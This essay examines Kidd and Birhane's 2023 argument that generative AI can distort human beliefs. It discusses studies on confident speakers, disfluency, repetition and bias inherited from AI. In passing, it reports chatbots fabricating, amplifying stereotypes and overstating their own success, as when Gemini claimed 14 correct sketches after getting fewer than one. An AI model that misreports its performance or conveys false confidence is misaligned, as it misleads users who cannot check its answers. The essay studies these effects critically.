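# Celeste Kidd on how generative AI can distort human beliefs

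## Celeste Kidd and the argument of her 2023 article

Celeste Kidd is a professor of psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how children and adults form beliefs and become sure of them. In June 2023 she and Abeba Birhane published a short article in *Science*, "How AI can distort human beliefs". They argued that chatbots and image generators can leave people with false or prejudiced beliefs, and that fixing the software afterwards does not correct those beliefs. Birhane was then a senior fellow in trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation and an adjunct assistant professor of computer science at Trinity College Dublin, according to Engineers Ireland's *Generative artificial intelligence models are encoding biases and negative stereotypes*.

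Kidd studies how people choose what to look at when the world holds far more information than they can take in, and how they decide to stop looking and make up their minds. She took her doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at the University of Rochester in 2013. The early entries in the Kidd Lab's *Research Papers* are mostly about very young children, covering topics such as what a toddler learns from hearing a speaker hesitate and which sequences of images hold a baby's attention (those neither too simple nor too complex). According to the speaker's note for Kidd's *How to Know* (2019), her group at Berkeley runs behavioural experiments, including eye-tracking and touchscreen tests with infants, and builds computational models of how people learn. Outside psychology, she is also known for her campaign to protect students from sexual misconduct, for which *Time* magazine included her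 among its People of the Year in 2017.

Her other long-standing subject is certainty, or how sure a person feels of a belief, whether or not it is true. In a statement of aims for the Child and Family Blog's *Celeste Kidd*, she listed "how people become certain" as a special interest of the lab. In a podcast interview, Imbue's *Celeste Kidd, UC Berkeley* (2022), she explained that the best predictor of whether people call themselves certain is whether they got the last few answers right, even when they then start getting answers wrong. She added that past some threshold of certainty, people disengage, and "it's very hard to motivate a person to revise that belief". Seven months later, she and Birhane applied that idea to AI.

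### A two-page Perspective

The article appeared as a Perspective in *Science*, volume 380, pages 1222 and 1223. Kidd and Birhane report no new experiment. They infer how AI products are likely to affect users from existing findings about how people learn. Kidd or Birhane is an author of six of the fifteen works they cite. Kidd's are on curiosity and certainty, and Birhane's are on the harms of AI and the habit of treating machines as persons. None of the cited experiments on people exposed participants to a chatbot or an image generator. The closest is research on the risk scores that some courts use in sentencing.

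The article is best read as a well-informed prediction. But Trinity College Dublin announced it under the headline *Generative AI models are encoding biases and negative stereotypes in their users*, which states as a present fact something that Kidd and Birhane had not measured. Their own title includes the word "can", though some sentences in the article are less guarded.

The argument relies mainly on four terms. A generative AI model learns from large amounts of data to produce text, images or other content on request; the article's examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Bard and the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is false content that a model presents as fact. Bias is a systematic skew in a model's outputs, such as a racial or gender stereotype. Belief distortion is a change that makes a person's belief less accurate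 or more stereotyped. Kidd and Birhane do not separate fabrication from bias for much of the article, but the two require different evidence. A researcher can check a single fabricated claim against the facts, but usually needs many outputs to detect a stereotype and many of a person's judgements to detect its effect on them.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning is compressed, and claims about machines and claims about minds often share a sentence. Pulled apart, it runs as follows.

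1. Generative AI models fabricate and carry bias in ordinary use, without anyone trying to deceive. This is a claim about models.
2. People form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when the source seems confident and knowledgeable. This is a claim about people. It reaches AI by way of a claim about models, that they answer fluently and give no sign of doubt.
3. The more often people meet a false statement or a skewed pattern, the more firmly they believe it. This too is about people, and Kidd and Birhane join it to a forecast that companies will build models into products that people already use.
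4. People ask questions when they are uncertain, and once they have an answer they no longer weigh evidence in the same way. This is wholly about people.
5. Fixing a model after its release therefore does not fix the beliefs of those who have already used it. This is the conclusion, and it needs claims of both kinds.

Kidd and Birhane were responding to some developers who had admitted that their models fabricate and stereotype, and had suggested that the public needed to use the systems so that engineers could find and deal with patterns of bad output. That policy is reasonable for an ordinary software fault, but Kidd and Birhane object that some users will have learned from a model's bad output by the time anyone notices the pattern.

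Kidd and Birhane argue that the human error rate is the wrong baseline for judging AI, in answer to defenders who often point out that people make mistakes too. People say "I think", pause and correct themselves, and a listener can use these uncertainty signals (cues that a speaker may be wrong) to discount what follows. Suppose a friend and a chatbot are wrong equally often. If the friend tends to hesitate over her worst answers and the chatbot gives all of its answers in the same assured tone, the chatbot may do more damage.

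Kidd and Birhane add that people readily see intention and intelligence where there is none, even in moving geometric shapes, and that products which "see", "draw" and "speak" encourage this tendency. They say companies have financial and legal reasons to encourage it further. From this they infer that a model's faulty outputs can influence beliefs more than search results and other algorithmic suggestions typically do. That may be right, but they cite no study that compares the two.

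Repetition matters to Kidd and Birhane mostly because of scale. A model built into a search engine or a phone reaches people many times a day, and the same fabrication can reach many people at once. They extend the point to bias with an example from the courts. If a risk-assessment system gives Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with identical criminal histories, a judge who sees hundreds of scores may absorb the pattern, and may keep expecting Black defendants to reoffend more often after the court stops using the system. They also describe a second loop, between generations of models, which is a forecast about technology and doesn't rely on psychology. Model output ends up on the web, and developers train the next models on the web, so one generation's distortions become training data for the next.

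The argument also concerns timing, which is Kidd's own area of research. People turn to a chatbot when they want to know something and have not made up their minds, which is when they are easiest to influence. An advertisement, by contrast, reaches people whether or not they are curious. Once people have an answer, they consider the matter settled and their curiosity drops, so by the time they see a correction a week later, they are no longer asking. Kidd and Birhane think the same holds for pictures. Someone who asks for an image of a doctor or a criminal is curious to see the result, and that curiosity ends when the image appears. They also expect the effects they describe to reinforce one another, since a person needs less information to become certain when it comes from a source that seems knowledgeable. Once many users of one system hold the same faulty belief, they can pass it to people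 who have never used the system.

The conclusion depends largely on the claim about timing. Even if models fabricated constantly, sounded certain and repeated their errors to millions of people, the developers' policy of fixing faults as they appear might still be tolerable if later corrections reliably fixed people's false beliefs. Kidd and Birhane argue that they don't, because people stop considering a question once they have an answer. They say correction is not easy, though not that it is impossible, and experiments can measure how hard it is in practice.

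The claims about models will also probably become outdated sooner than the claims about people, because human curiosity will not change with the next release. "No uncertainty representations" described the systems of early 2023, and a developer can try to train a model to hedge. If that works, the link between human trust and machine error weakens, and someone has to check it again for each new generation of models.

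### What Kidd and Birhane asked for

Kidd and Birhane's most urgent request was for psychologists and computer scientists to measure together how generative models affect people's beliefs. They wanted this done while the technology was still new, because they expected the opportunity to shrink as the systems spread. They did not explain why, but one clear reason is that to find out what a technology does to its users, researchers need people who have not used it yet.

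Kidd and Birhane gave priority to children and marginalised groups. Children's knowledge is still forming, and they are more inclined than adults to treat a device as a person. Marginalised groups, they argue, are disproportionately affected by both the fabrications and the negative stereotypes in model outputs. Kidd's lab has since moved a little towards studying children's use of generative AI. Its publication list includes a 2025 preprint, written with Rania Abdelghani and others, on how middle-school pupils question ChatGPT and judge its answers. It is the only title on the list that names a generative AI model.

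Kidd and Birhane's most practical request concerns audits of AI models, which ordinarily count errors and test for bias. They want independent auditors to also measure how knowledgeable users think a model is and how far they trust what it tells them. This follows from their argument about confidence. The harm a model does depends on how often it is wrong and how readily people believe it when it is, so a model with few errors and very trusting users could distort more beliefs than a less accurate one that everybody doubts. Kidd and Birhane suggest that auditors could use both kinds of measurement to estimate the damage before it happens. They do not say how to combine the two or what level of trust would be too high, so a regulator who wanted to act on the proposal would have to work that out.

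Finally, they asked for money to educate the public, policymakers and scientists in other fields about what the models can and cannot do. This request follows from their argument. If people believe a source more when they think it is knowledgeable, then a company that exaggerates its model's abilities makes the model's errors more persuasive, and a sober public description makes them less so.

### From recommendation algorithms to chatbots

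Kidd had worried about how a different technology affected beliefs for some years before chatbots became popular. On 9 December 2019 she gave a keynote called "How to Know" in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In the abstract, Kidd (2019) promised to explain why people sometimes hold beliefs that the available evidence contradicts, and how understanding curiosity might help engineers "design systems that better support access to truth and reality".

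*Notes from NeurIPS 2019* (Henry, 2019), written by an attendee, gives the fullest account of Kidd's talk and lists five things she thought everyone in machine learning should know. First, people revise their beliefs continuously, so every bowl they come across slightly changes their idea of a bowl. Second, certainty reduces interest, so someone who thinks they know the answer will not check it and may reject the right answer when shown it. Third, certainty comes from feedback. In her lab's task, where people had to work out the rule behind a made-up category, their certainty had little to do with how sure an ideal reasoner would have been. Fourth, less feedback may make people overconfident. Fifth, people form beliefs quickly, and early evidence counts for more than late evidence.

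From these she drew a conclusion about recommendation algorithms, the software that selects which video or post a person sees next. If early evidence counts for more, then the order in which a platform presents information affects what its users end up believing, and a platform has to present it in some order. "There is no such thing as a neutral tech platform," she told the audience, in a line that the Dukakis Institute's *The battle for ethical AI* reproduces from a report in *Nature*. Her example, according to Henry's notes, was someone who watches a run of videos that all claim the earth is flat. That person gets what feels like confirmation and may be certain before seeing any contrary evidence. VentureBeat reported her warning that people can come to believe falsehoods quickly when a system recommends whatever keeps them engaged.

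In an interview for VentureBeat's *Top minds in machine learning predict where AI is going in 2020*, Kidd criticized people in the industry who deny responsibility by saying that they are not "the moderator of truth", calling that "a dishonest stance". She also rejected the idea that neural networks are black boxes nobody can understand, saying that brains are black boxes too and scientists have learned a lot about them.

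Kidd gave *How to Know* again at UCLA in April 2021, with the same abstract. The talk already included the 2023 article's points about certainty shutting down curiosity and about early evidence, but, at least in Henry's notes, it did not discuss the confident speaker. A recommendation algorithm chooses among things people have made without asserting anything itself, whereas a chatbot composes an assertion in fluent prose in reply to a question the user has just typed. The article therefore needed evidence on how people decide whom to believe, which the argument about platforms had not required.

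Kidd has continued to speak publicly about the subject. In December 2024 she gave a talk at World Summit AI Qatar titled "How AI distorts human beliefs", without the "can" in the article's title. She was also the guest on the first episode of AI Skeptics, a podcast by Cathy O'Neil and Jake Appel that O'Neil announced in mathbabe's *New podcast!! AI Skeptics* (2026). Kidd and Birhane thank O'Neil, among others, for comments on the 2023 article. Kidd returned to the podcast on 16 March 2026 for an episode that mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026) describes as a conversation on how people change their minds.

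## Why people believe a source that sounds sure

Most of the evidence for Kidd and Birhane's first psychological premise, about confident and knowledgeable sources, comes from experiments on young children, who have to take other people's word for much of what they learn.

### Knowledge, confidence and track record

On this point, the 2023 article cites *Learning Words from Knowledgeable versus Ignorant Speakers* (Sabbagh and Baldwin, 2001), in which a speaker taught two new words to 48 three- and four-year-olds. The speaker either seemed to know what the words referred to or admitted ignorance, and children learned better from the knowledgeable speaker. A second study, again with 48 children, separated sounding unsure from not knowing. The speaker always expressed uncertainty, but he told some children that he had made the object himself (so he ought to know its name) and others that a friend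 had made it. Four-year-olds learned better when he was the maker, while three-year-olds learned rather poorly either way. This suggests that by about four, children can consider whether a speaker has reason to know a word, even when he sounds unsure.

Kidd and Birhane describe the result as children learning more from someone who asserts knowledge. The first study doesn't quite show that, because it compared a speaker who claimed to know with one who admitted he didn't. Children may have trusted the second speaker less without trusting the first any more than usual. This distinction matters little for chatbots, since one that never admits ignorance wouldn't lose trust by doing so.

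Kidd's own lab later tested confidence more directly. In *Children Use the Relative Confidence of People With Conflicting Perspectives*, Baer, Engelmann and Kidd (2025) asked 92 children aged five to ten to help a monster detective find a culprit. On each of 12 trials, a child saw four suspects who differed in one respect, such as having 9, 10, 11 or 12 spots, and heard from two witnesses. A confident witness spoke fast and fairly loudly and said "I'm really sure". An unconfident one spoke slowly, with a rising pitch, and said "I guess". When the witnesses disagreed with unequal confidence, children aged five to seven picked the more confident witness's suspect on 54% of trials and children aged eight to ten on 60%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the witnesses disagreed with equal confidence, the older children often picked the suspect in between (48% of trials), while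 the younger ones did so no more often than chance.

The children could judge the witnesses only by what they said and how they said it. Listeners in that position will tend to believe a source that always sounds sure over an honest person who hesitates. Kidd and Birhane fear something similar with generative AI, but neither witness was a machine, and children still went against the confident one on at least 40% of trials.

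Outside the laboratory, people often know who was right before, which is a better guide than tone. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that 96 four- and five-year-olds generally preferred a confident speaker to a hesitant one. But when the hesitant speaker had the better record, older children were more likely than younger ones to side with that speaker. In three experiments with 662 children aged 3 to 12, Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020) studied calibration, the match between a person's confidence and their accuracy. From about age four, children preferred a confident person whose confidence had been justified to one whose confidence hadn't. But even seven- and eight-year-olds ignored whether a hesitant person's hesitation was justified.

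Baer and colleagues cite both studies when they describe confidence as a high-priority cue that can outweigh accuracy. That description is hard to reconcile with the age trend in the first study. A fairer reading is that confidence sways people most when they can't check whether a source is right. People who ask a chatbot a question are usually in this position. They often never learn whether the answer was right, so they don't build up a record of the chatbot's accuracy.

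In *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?*, Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that four- and five-year-olds mostly take a speaker's confidence to be about the statement at hand, not a sign of how knowledgeable the person is in general. This is somewhat encouraging for developers. If adults do the same with software, they would still trust the strong answers of a model that hedged only its weak ones.

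### What hesitation tells a listener

Adults talking to one another produce about six disfluencies (an "uh", a repeated word, an abandoned phrase) per hundred words. In 2011 Kidd, White and Aslin, in *Toddlers use speech disfluencies to predict speakers' referential intentions*, showed that children start early to use these to predict what a speaker will name. They sat 16 toddlers of about two and a half in front of an eye-tracker that displayed two objects, one familiar and one new. A voice named the familiar object twice, then told the toddlers to look at one of the two, either fluently ("Look at the ball!") or with a disfluency ("Look at thee, uh, ball!"). The new object had a made-up name. In the two seconds before the name came, the toddlers spent 68% of their looking time on the new object if they heard the "uh" and 54% if they didn't. A group of 16 children aged about two showed a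 smaller difference (57% against 49%) that wasn't statistically significant, and a group aged about 18 months showed none.

These toddlers were predicting which object the speaker was about to name, not deciding whether to believe her. Kidd and colleagues also leave open whether a toddler understands that the speaker is having trouble or has only noticed that "uh" tends to come before new things.

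Katherine White, one of Kidd's co-authors on that study, later came closer to the question of belief in *That's thee, uuh blicket! How does disfluency affect children's word learning?* (White, Nilsen and colleagues, 2019). The researchers showed 31 three- and four-year-olds pairs of puppets in which one puppet said "uhhh" before naming every object. The two puppets then gave the same new word to different objects. Children sided with the fluent puppet more often than chance on the first two trials, but not on the next two, when the same puppets came back. A second group of 31 four-year-olds, told that one speaker knew a lot and the other didn't, also preferred the fluent one. But when a single speaker taught 62 children new words, some after a disfluency and some without, the children recognised both kinds equally well.

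That last result complicates Kidd and Birhane's argument. Hesitation influences a child's choice between two speakers, but a child who hears only one speaker seems to learn the word even when that speaker hesitates. A person using a chatbot usually has only one speaker too. However, recognising a word is different from being sure of a fact, and adults may discount hesitant speakers more than children do. White and colleagues cite earlier work in which adults thought a speaker was less likely to know an answer if it began with a filled pause. Still, it would be rash to assume that making a chatbot say "um" when it is uncertain would protect its users.

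Kidd puts great weight on such cues. In 2023 she told Scientific American, in *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, that a long pause, an "um", a hand gesture or a shift of the eyes can tell a listener that a speaker isn't certain, and that machines give no such indication. "This is a huge problem," she said. She knew that some developers were adding uncertainty signals to finished systems, but thought it hard to engineer a substitute for the human ones. One plausible reason is that a person's "uh" usually comes from difficulty finding a word, which makes it fairly reliable evidence, whereas a company chooses how its chatbot hedges and can choose badly.

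### Seeing a mind in the machine

The evidence that people see minds in things that act is much older. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story, commonly about two men and a woman. The one who described the film in geometric terms still called the large triangle "he" near the end. In a second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 women to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person the large triangle was. Thirty-five used words such as aggressive, mean or bully.

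This is strong evidence that people describe movement in terms of intentions with very little prompting. The film couldn't test whether they also believe what a moving thing tells them, because it contained no claims to believe. One participant wrote her account as a comedy about "lovers in the two-dimensional world", so she presumably knew she was watching shapes. Kidd and Birhane nevertheless infer that people who see a model as a knowing agent will adopt its information faster and with more certainty. They also cite the film study for the claim that confident agents sway people more, but they probably meant to cite Sabbagh and Baldwin, the entry before it in their reference list.

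Trust in a machine may not require anthropomorphism. People trust a calculator without thinking it means anything by its answer. Kidd's remarks to Scientific American partly support this idea. She said that a source influences people according to how intelligent they think it is, and that people grant AI authority in part because companies market it as drawing on the sum of human knowledge. The magazine cited some support from an experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute with a fake diagnostic AI, in which participants who reported more trust in automation tended to copy more of its errors. This is a correlation, but it concerns trust in automation in general, not how human the system seemed.

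### How students judged ChatGPT's answers

Kidd has since co-written *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), a study that gave 63 French students aged 14 and 15 six science problems each and let them use ChatGPT 3.5. The students rated every answer as useless, as general or incomplete, or as the information they needed. Separately, the researchers sorted the answers into high-level ones, which helped a student understand a mechanism or draw an inference, and low-level ones, which were vague or circular, or gave only isolated facts.

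Students gave one of the top two ratings to 75.9% of the high-level answers and 71.4% of the low-level ones. The researchers also used d′, a standard measure of discrimination, to assess how well students told good answers from poor ones. It converts the rates at which a student accepted good and poor answers to z-scores, then subtracts the second from the first. Zero means no discrimination, and the students averaged 0.07. Only 14 of the 63 ever asked a follow-up question. Students with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at judging its answers, as were those who had said they already knew something about the topic.

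The results fit Kidd's view that people who think highly of a source examine it less, but they are weaker evidence for belief distortion than they seem. A "low-level" answer was a shallow one, which can still be true, so the study doesn't measure whether students believe fabrications. The study also counted the middle rating as acceptance, although a student who calls a vague answer "incomplete" has arguably judged it correctly. Abdelghani and colleagues partly blame ChatGPT's authoritative tone, but they didn't vary the tone or compare ChatGPT with a teacher or a textbook, so a vague paragraph in a book may satisfy fourteen-year-olds just as easily.

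The habit also seems to respond to teaching, at least briefly. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, and two days later compared 76 students who had attended with 40 who hadn't. All of them received some suggested prompts that left out important information. After using one of these, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, and the others 27.9%. Classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable, and 27 workshop students missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The gap is still large, and it suggests that sounding sure is less of an advantage once listeners have practised asking whether an answer is good enough.

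### Uncertainty inside the model and on the screen

Kidd and Birhane's claims about the software need more correction than their claims about people. They wrote that generative models have "no uncertainty representations" and that the models' architecture can't distinguish fact from fiction. The first claim was a fair enough description of what chatbot users saw in early 2023, but it is wrong about the inside of a language model. A language model gives a probability to each candidate for the next word, and those probabilities are a rough representation of uncertainty. They are rough because the model may split its probability between two wordings of the same fact, or put nearly all of it on a popular falsehood.

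A model's internal confidence helps users only if it tracks accuracy and reaches them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well users and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded explanations to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

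The narrowing of the second gap is evidence against the "fact from fiction" claim. Passing a model's internal confidence on to users could hardly have helped them separate right answers from wrong ones if that confidence carried no information about truth. Models can make the distinction imperfectly, but their ordinary prose doesn't show it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) also faults models for failing to convey their uncertainty, and warns that people over-rely on wrong answers as a result. This criticism is arguably harder on developers than the original, since it means they have useful information about uncertainty that their products don't pass on.

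Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't reliably show how likely it is to be right. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study from Carnegie Mellon University in which Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues gave people and four language models the same tasks, including trivia questions, predictions of football games and a drawing game like Pictionary. Both groups were overconfident beforehand and had fairly similar success rates, but afterwards only the people lowered their estimates. In the most extreme case, Google's Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4 right. Over two years of data collection, the researchers saw overconfidence in successive versions of the models, though Anthropic's Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the others. All of these models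 are now old. Oppenheimer also pointed out that on a question like the population of London, a chatbot would have looked up the answer and been perfectly calibrated.

Even accurate signals of doubt can have unintended effects on users. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on where to place these signals. Cues on single tokens (words or pieces of words) made people agree with the AI more overall, apparently without helping them spot its errors. One possible explanation is that marking a few words as uncertain makes the unmarked ones seem reliable. Cues about the AI's answer as a whole lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Cues about relations did too, but people who saw them also clicked fewer links, ran fewer web searches, and said they relied on the AI more.

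Kidd was right that adding uncertainty signals afterwards is difficult, but the rewording result shows that it can work. The missing signals are therefore a design problem that can be fixed.

### Whether the argument needs AI to be overhyped

Kidd and Birhane wrote in 2023 that exaggerated claims fed a "popular misconception" that models exceed human-level reasoning. That criticism is now outdated, because by late 2026 models had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Someone who believes that models can outreason most people in at least some fields is correct.

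Even without the complaint, the argument holds if users trust an answer more than its reliability warrants. Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong and its users believe 40% of the wrong answers. They end up with 8 false beliefs. If a better model gets only 10 wrong, but its reputation leads users to believe 90% of the wrong answers, they end up with 9, slightly more than with the less accurate model.

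A model's ability still matters. Even if users believe every answer, a better model that is wrong on fewer than 8 questions in 100 leaves them with fewer false beliefs per question than the old one did. It could then do more total harm only if people asked it many more questions. Those users would also pick up more true beliefs, which Kidd and Birhane don't count.

A model's error rate also depends heavily on what people ask. Bittel cites a 2024 study in which language models gave false information in 69 to 88% of legal queries, though similar models at the time could easily give the population of London. Those figures shouldn't be applied to the models of 2026, but the unevenness matters. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify a model's proof, but a tenant who asks about an eviction notice often can't verify the reply, and a correct proof is little evidence that the reply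 is reliable. If Kidd is right that people are influenced more by sources they perceive as intelligent, real successes in mathematics will raise people's trust in answers about everything else, probably more effectively than advertising did.

### Humans as a baseline

The Carnegie Mellon results give some support to Kidd and Birhane's refusal to judge AI by the human error rate. People and models had roughly equal error rates, but only the people noticed afterwards how badly they had done, a difference that error rates alone don't show.

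But the contrast they draw between people who signal doubt and models that don't is partly a contrast between speech and writing. Newspapers, textbooks and web pages don't pause or say "um" either, and chatbots often replace these. Writers can hedge in words, but so can models. People are also often confident and wrong, both in speech and in print, which is why it is useful for children to learn about calibration.

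Without any human comparison, a regulator could not tell whether a chatbot makes its users' beliefs better or worse than they would otherwise have been. It would be better to compare how often people come away believing something false after using the chatbot and after using whatever they would have consulted instead. Kidd and Birhane's proposed audits would measure this for the chatbot, but the same audit would also have to be run on search results, textbooks and friends.

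## How repetition passes errors and bias from models to people

Kidd and Birhane's second premise is that the more often people encounter a fabrication or a biased output, the more firmly they believe it. The article treats three processes as one, though each needs separate evidence. A person can read the same false statement several times. A person can also see hundreds of different outputs that share a bias, and absorb it without reading one false sentence. And a single model can give the same wrong answer to millions of people, each of whom sees it once.

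### One false statement, many times

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after encountering it repeatedly. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement feel familiar and easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is usually sensible because, as the psychologist Lisa Fazio points out in Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020), a statement people hear many times is generally more likely to be true than one they hear for the first time. Children already use repetition as a sign of truth at age five.

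Most experiments on the effect compare statements seen once with statements seen twice within half an hour. Kidd and Birhane cite a more realistic experiment from 2022, reported in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*. Fazio, Pillai and Patel texted trivia to 435 Americans, five messages a day for 15 days, and asked only how interesting each item was. On day 16 the participants rated how true various statements were, from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). The analysis covered ten of these statements, five true and five false ("Lima is the capital of Chile"), which each person had seen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the final survey.

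Going from one view to two raised belief about as much as going from eight to sixteen. Fazio and colleagues report a gain of 0.251 points per unit of the natural logarithm of views, which would make a statement seen 16 times about 0.7 points more believable than one seen once. The way they coded the variable suggests that 0.251 is instead the gain per doubling, which would make the difference about one point. Either difference would be large, since true statements scored only 0.93 points higher than false ones.

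But the false statements averaged 3.87, just under "possibly true". Repetition moved people from undecided to leaning towards belief, some way short of the certainty that worries Kidd. It raised belief in true statements just as much.

Kidd and Birhane cite this experiment for the claim that repetition makes people more likely to believe even statements that contradict what they already know. The experiment couldn't have shown that, because Fazio and colleagues deliberately chose trivia that people mostly don't know. The claim is still sound. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, reviewed the research and concluded that repetition increases belief even in claims that are implausible or contradict prior knowledge. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, reached a similar conclusion about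 implausible statements.

How well this applies to AI depends on the product. Few people ask a chatbot the same question sixteen times, and the chatbot may not give the same answer each time. An AI summary shown above search results is a closer match, as is a fabrication that people copy onto web pages. Fazio and colleagues also mention studies in which repetition had less effect on people who had judged a statement's accuracy when they first saw it. Users who consider whether a claim is accurate when they first read it may therefore be somewhat protected from the effect of later repetition.

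### Risk scores in court

Bias rarely takes the form of a statement that someone could check. Kidd and Birhane cite two sources for their example of a judge who keeps a racial skew learned from risk scores, but neither fully supports it.

Green and Chen (2019) ran the experiment in *Disparate Interactions* on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and studied decisions about release before trial, not sentencing. NeurIPS's summary of a talk on this and related work, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, reports that participants who saw risk scores showed additional bias and became more averse to risk. This supports the idea that a score can skew a decision while people can see it, but it is not evidence about judges or about habits that remain after the score is removed.

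The other source is a 2018 chapter by Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford. Kidd and Birhane quote her suggestion that judges "may" change their sentencing to match an algorithm's predictions, through something like anchoring (staying close to a number one has just seen). Christin's own fieldwork partly suggests otherwise. She found a gap between the intended and actual uses of such tools, according to Stanford University's *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites her work as an example of professionals resisting an algorithm because they feel it threatens their power. The institute also describes a case in which judges systematically departed from a tool's recommendations, which limited both its harms and its benefits. Judges who disregard the scores presumably learn less from them.

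Kidd has made the same argument about the police. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing software, which its police department had used to decide where to send officers. Kidd told Scientific American that after years of use, officials might have internalised the software's likely bias. Her suggestion, like the courtroom example, still needs evidence that the bias persists after people stop using the software.

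### A fake diagnostic aid

Four months after the article, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this experimentally in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of 2,500 dark and light cells. A sample was positive or negative depending on which colour was in the majority. Some participants also saw a diagnostic label that supposedly came from an AI. The label was right for most samples but always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. Participants who saw no label classified even those samples correctly more than 90% of the time.

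In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten tricky samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The AI was available throughout, so this showed only that people follow bad advice. In the second experiment (199 people), one group lost the AI partway through. In the third (197 people), one group lost the AI and the other gained it. The table shows the share of tricky samples each group got wrong.

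| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

After losing the AI's help, people kept making its errors at more than three times the rate of people who had never had it. Their answers also leaned in the direction of the AI's errors on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never advised them on. That makes it less likely that they were just slow to start paying attention again. The group that began alone did the task well until the AI was introduced and then followed it, so practice didn't protect them. About 81% of participants in the third experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes.

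The spread within the AI groups was about as large as the average, which suggests that some people copied the AI most of the time and others hardly ever did.

Joseph Kvedar, a Harvard dermatologist who edits the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, told *Scientific American* that the study had very limited implications for physicians because it involved no trained medical professionals and no approved diagnostic software. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute agreed, saying the premise wasn't consistent with medical imaging. Kvedar still thought the design was almost flawless as psychology. The evidence on real clinicians is thin. In a later paper, Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions.

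The lack of a delay before participants worked alone is a bigger problem for Kidd and Birhane's purposes. Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence people "in the long term", but their participants began working alone as soon as the assisted phase ended. A bias that lasts for another 25 or 40 images may not last a week, let alone the rest of a judge's career.

### Small biases that grow

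Vicente and Matute wrote the bias into their fake AI, whereas Glickman and Sharot (2024) let a real AI learn it from people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports their series of experiments, which had 1,401 participants in total. In one, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on those answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time.

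The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When training labels are inconsistent, a model can improve its score by favouring the more common label. Glickman and Sharot tested this with two artificial sets of labels. The classifier reproduced a three-point bias towards "sad" without enlarging it when the labels were otherwise accurate, but labelled everything "sad" when they were random with the same bias.

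Next, new participants judged the faces, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their own. When the classifier disagreed with them, they switched 32.7% of the time, compared with 11.3% for participants who saw another person's answers instead. Most of that gap came from the label. People switched 31.8% of the time when the researchers labeled human answers as an AI's, and 16.8% of the time when they labeled the AI's answers as a person's. This fits Kidd's view that people give AI extra authority, at least on a task where they may expect a computer to do better.

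People may have switched their answers only out of deference, so the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's are a better measure of whether their own judgment changed. They initially answered "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. Among people who were shown human answers, the rate rose from 49.0% to 54.6% if they believed the answers came from an AI, with no such increase if they knew the answers were human.

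Kidd has argued that a model can easily become more skewed than people are. In Scientific American, she cited a 2023 Bloomberg analysis which found that generative AI may display stronger racial and gender biases than humans do. Glickman and Sharot tested how biased AI images affect viewers. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men, though men of all races hold only 44.3% of these jobs in the United States. In an experiment with 100 people, participants repeatedly chose which of six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and chose again. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead,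 the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

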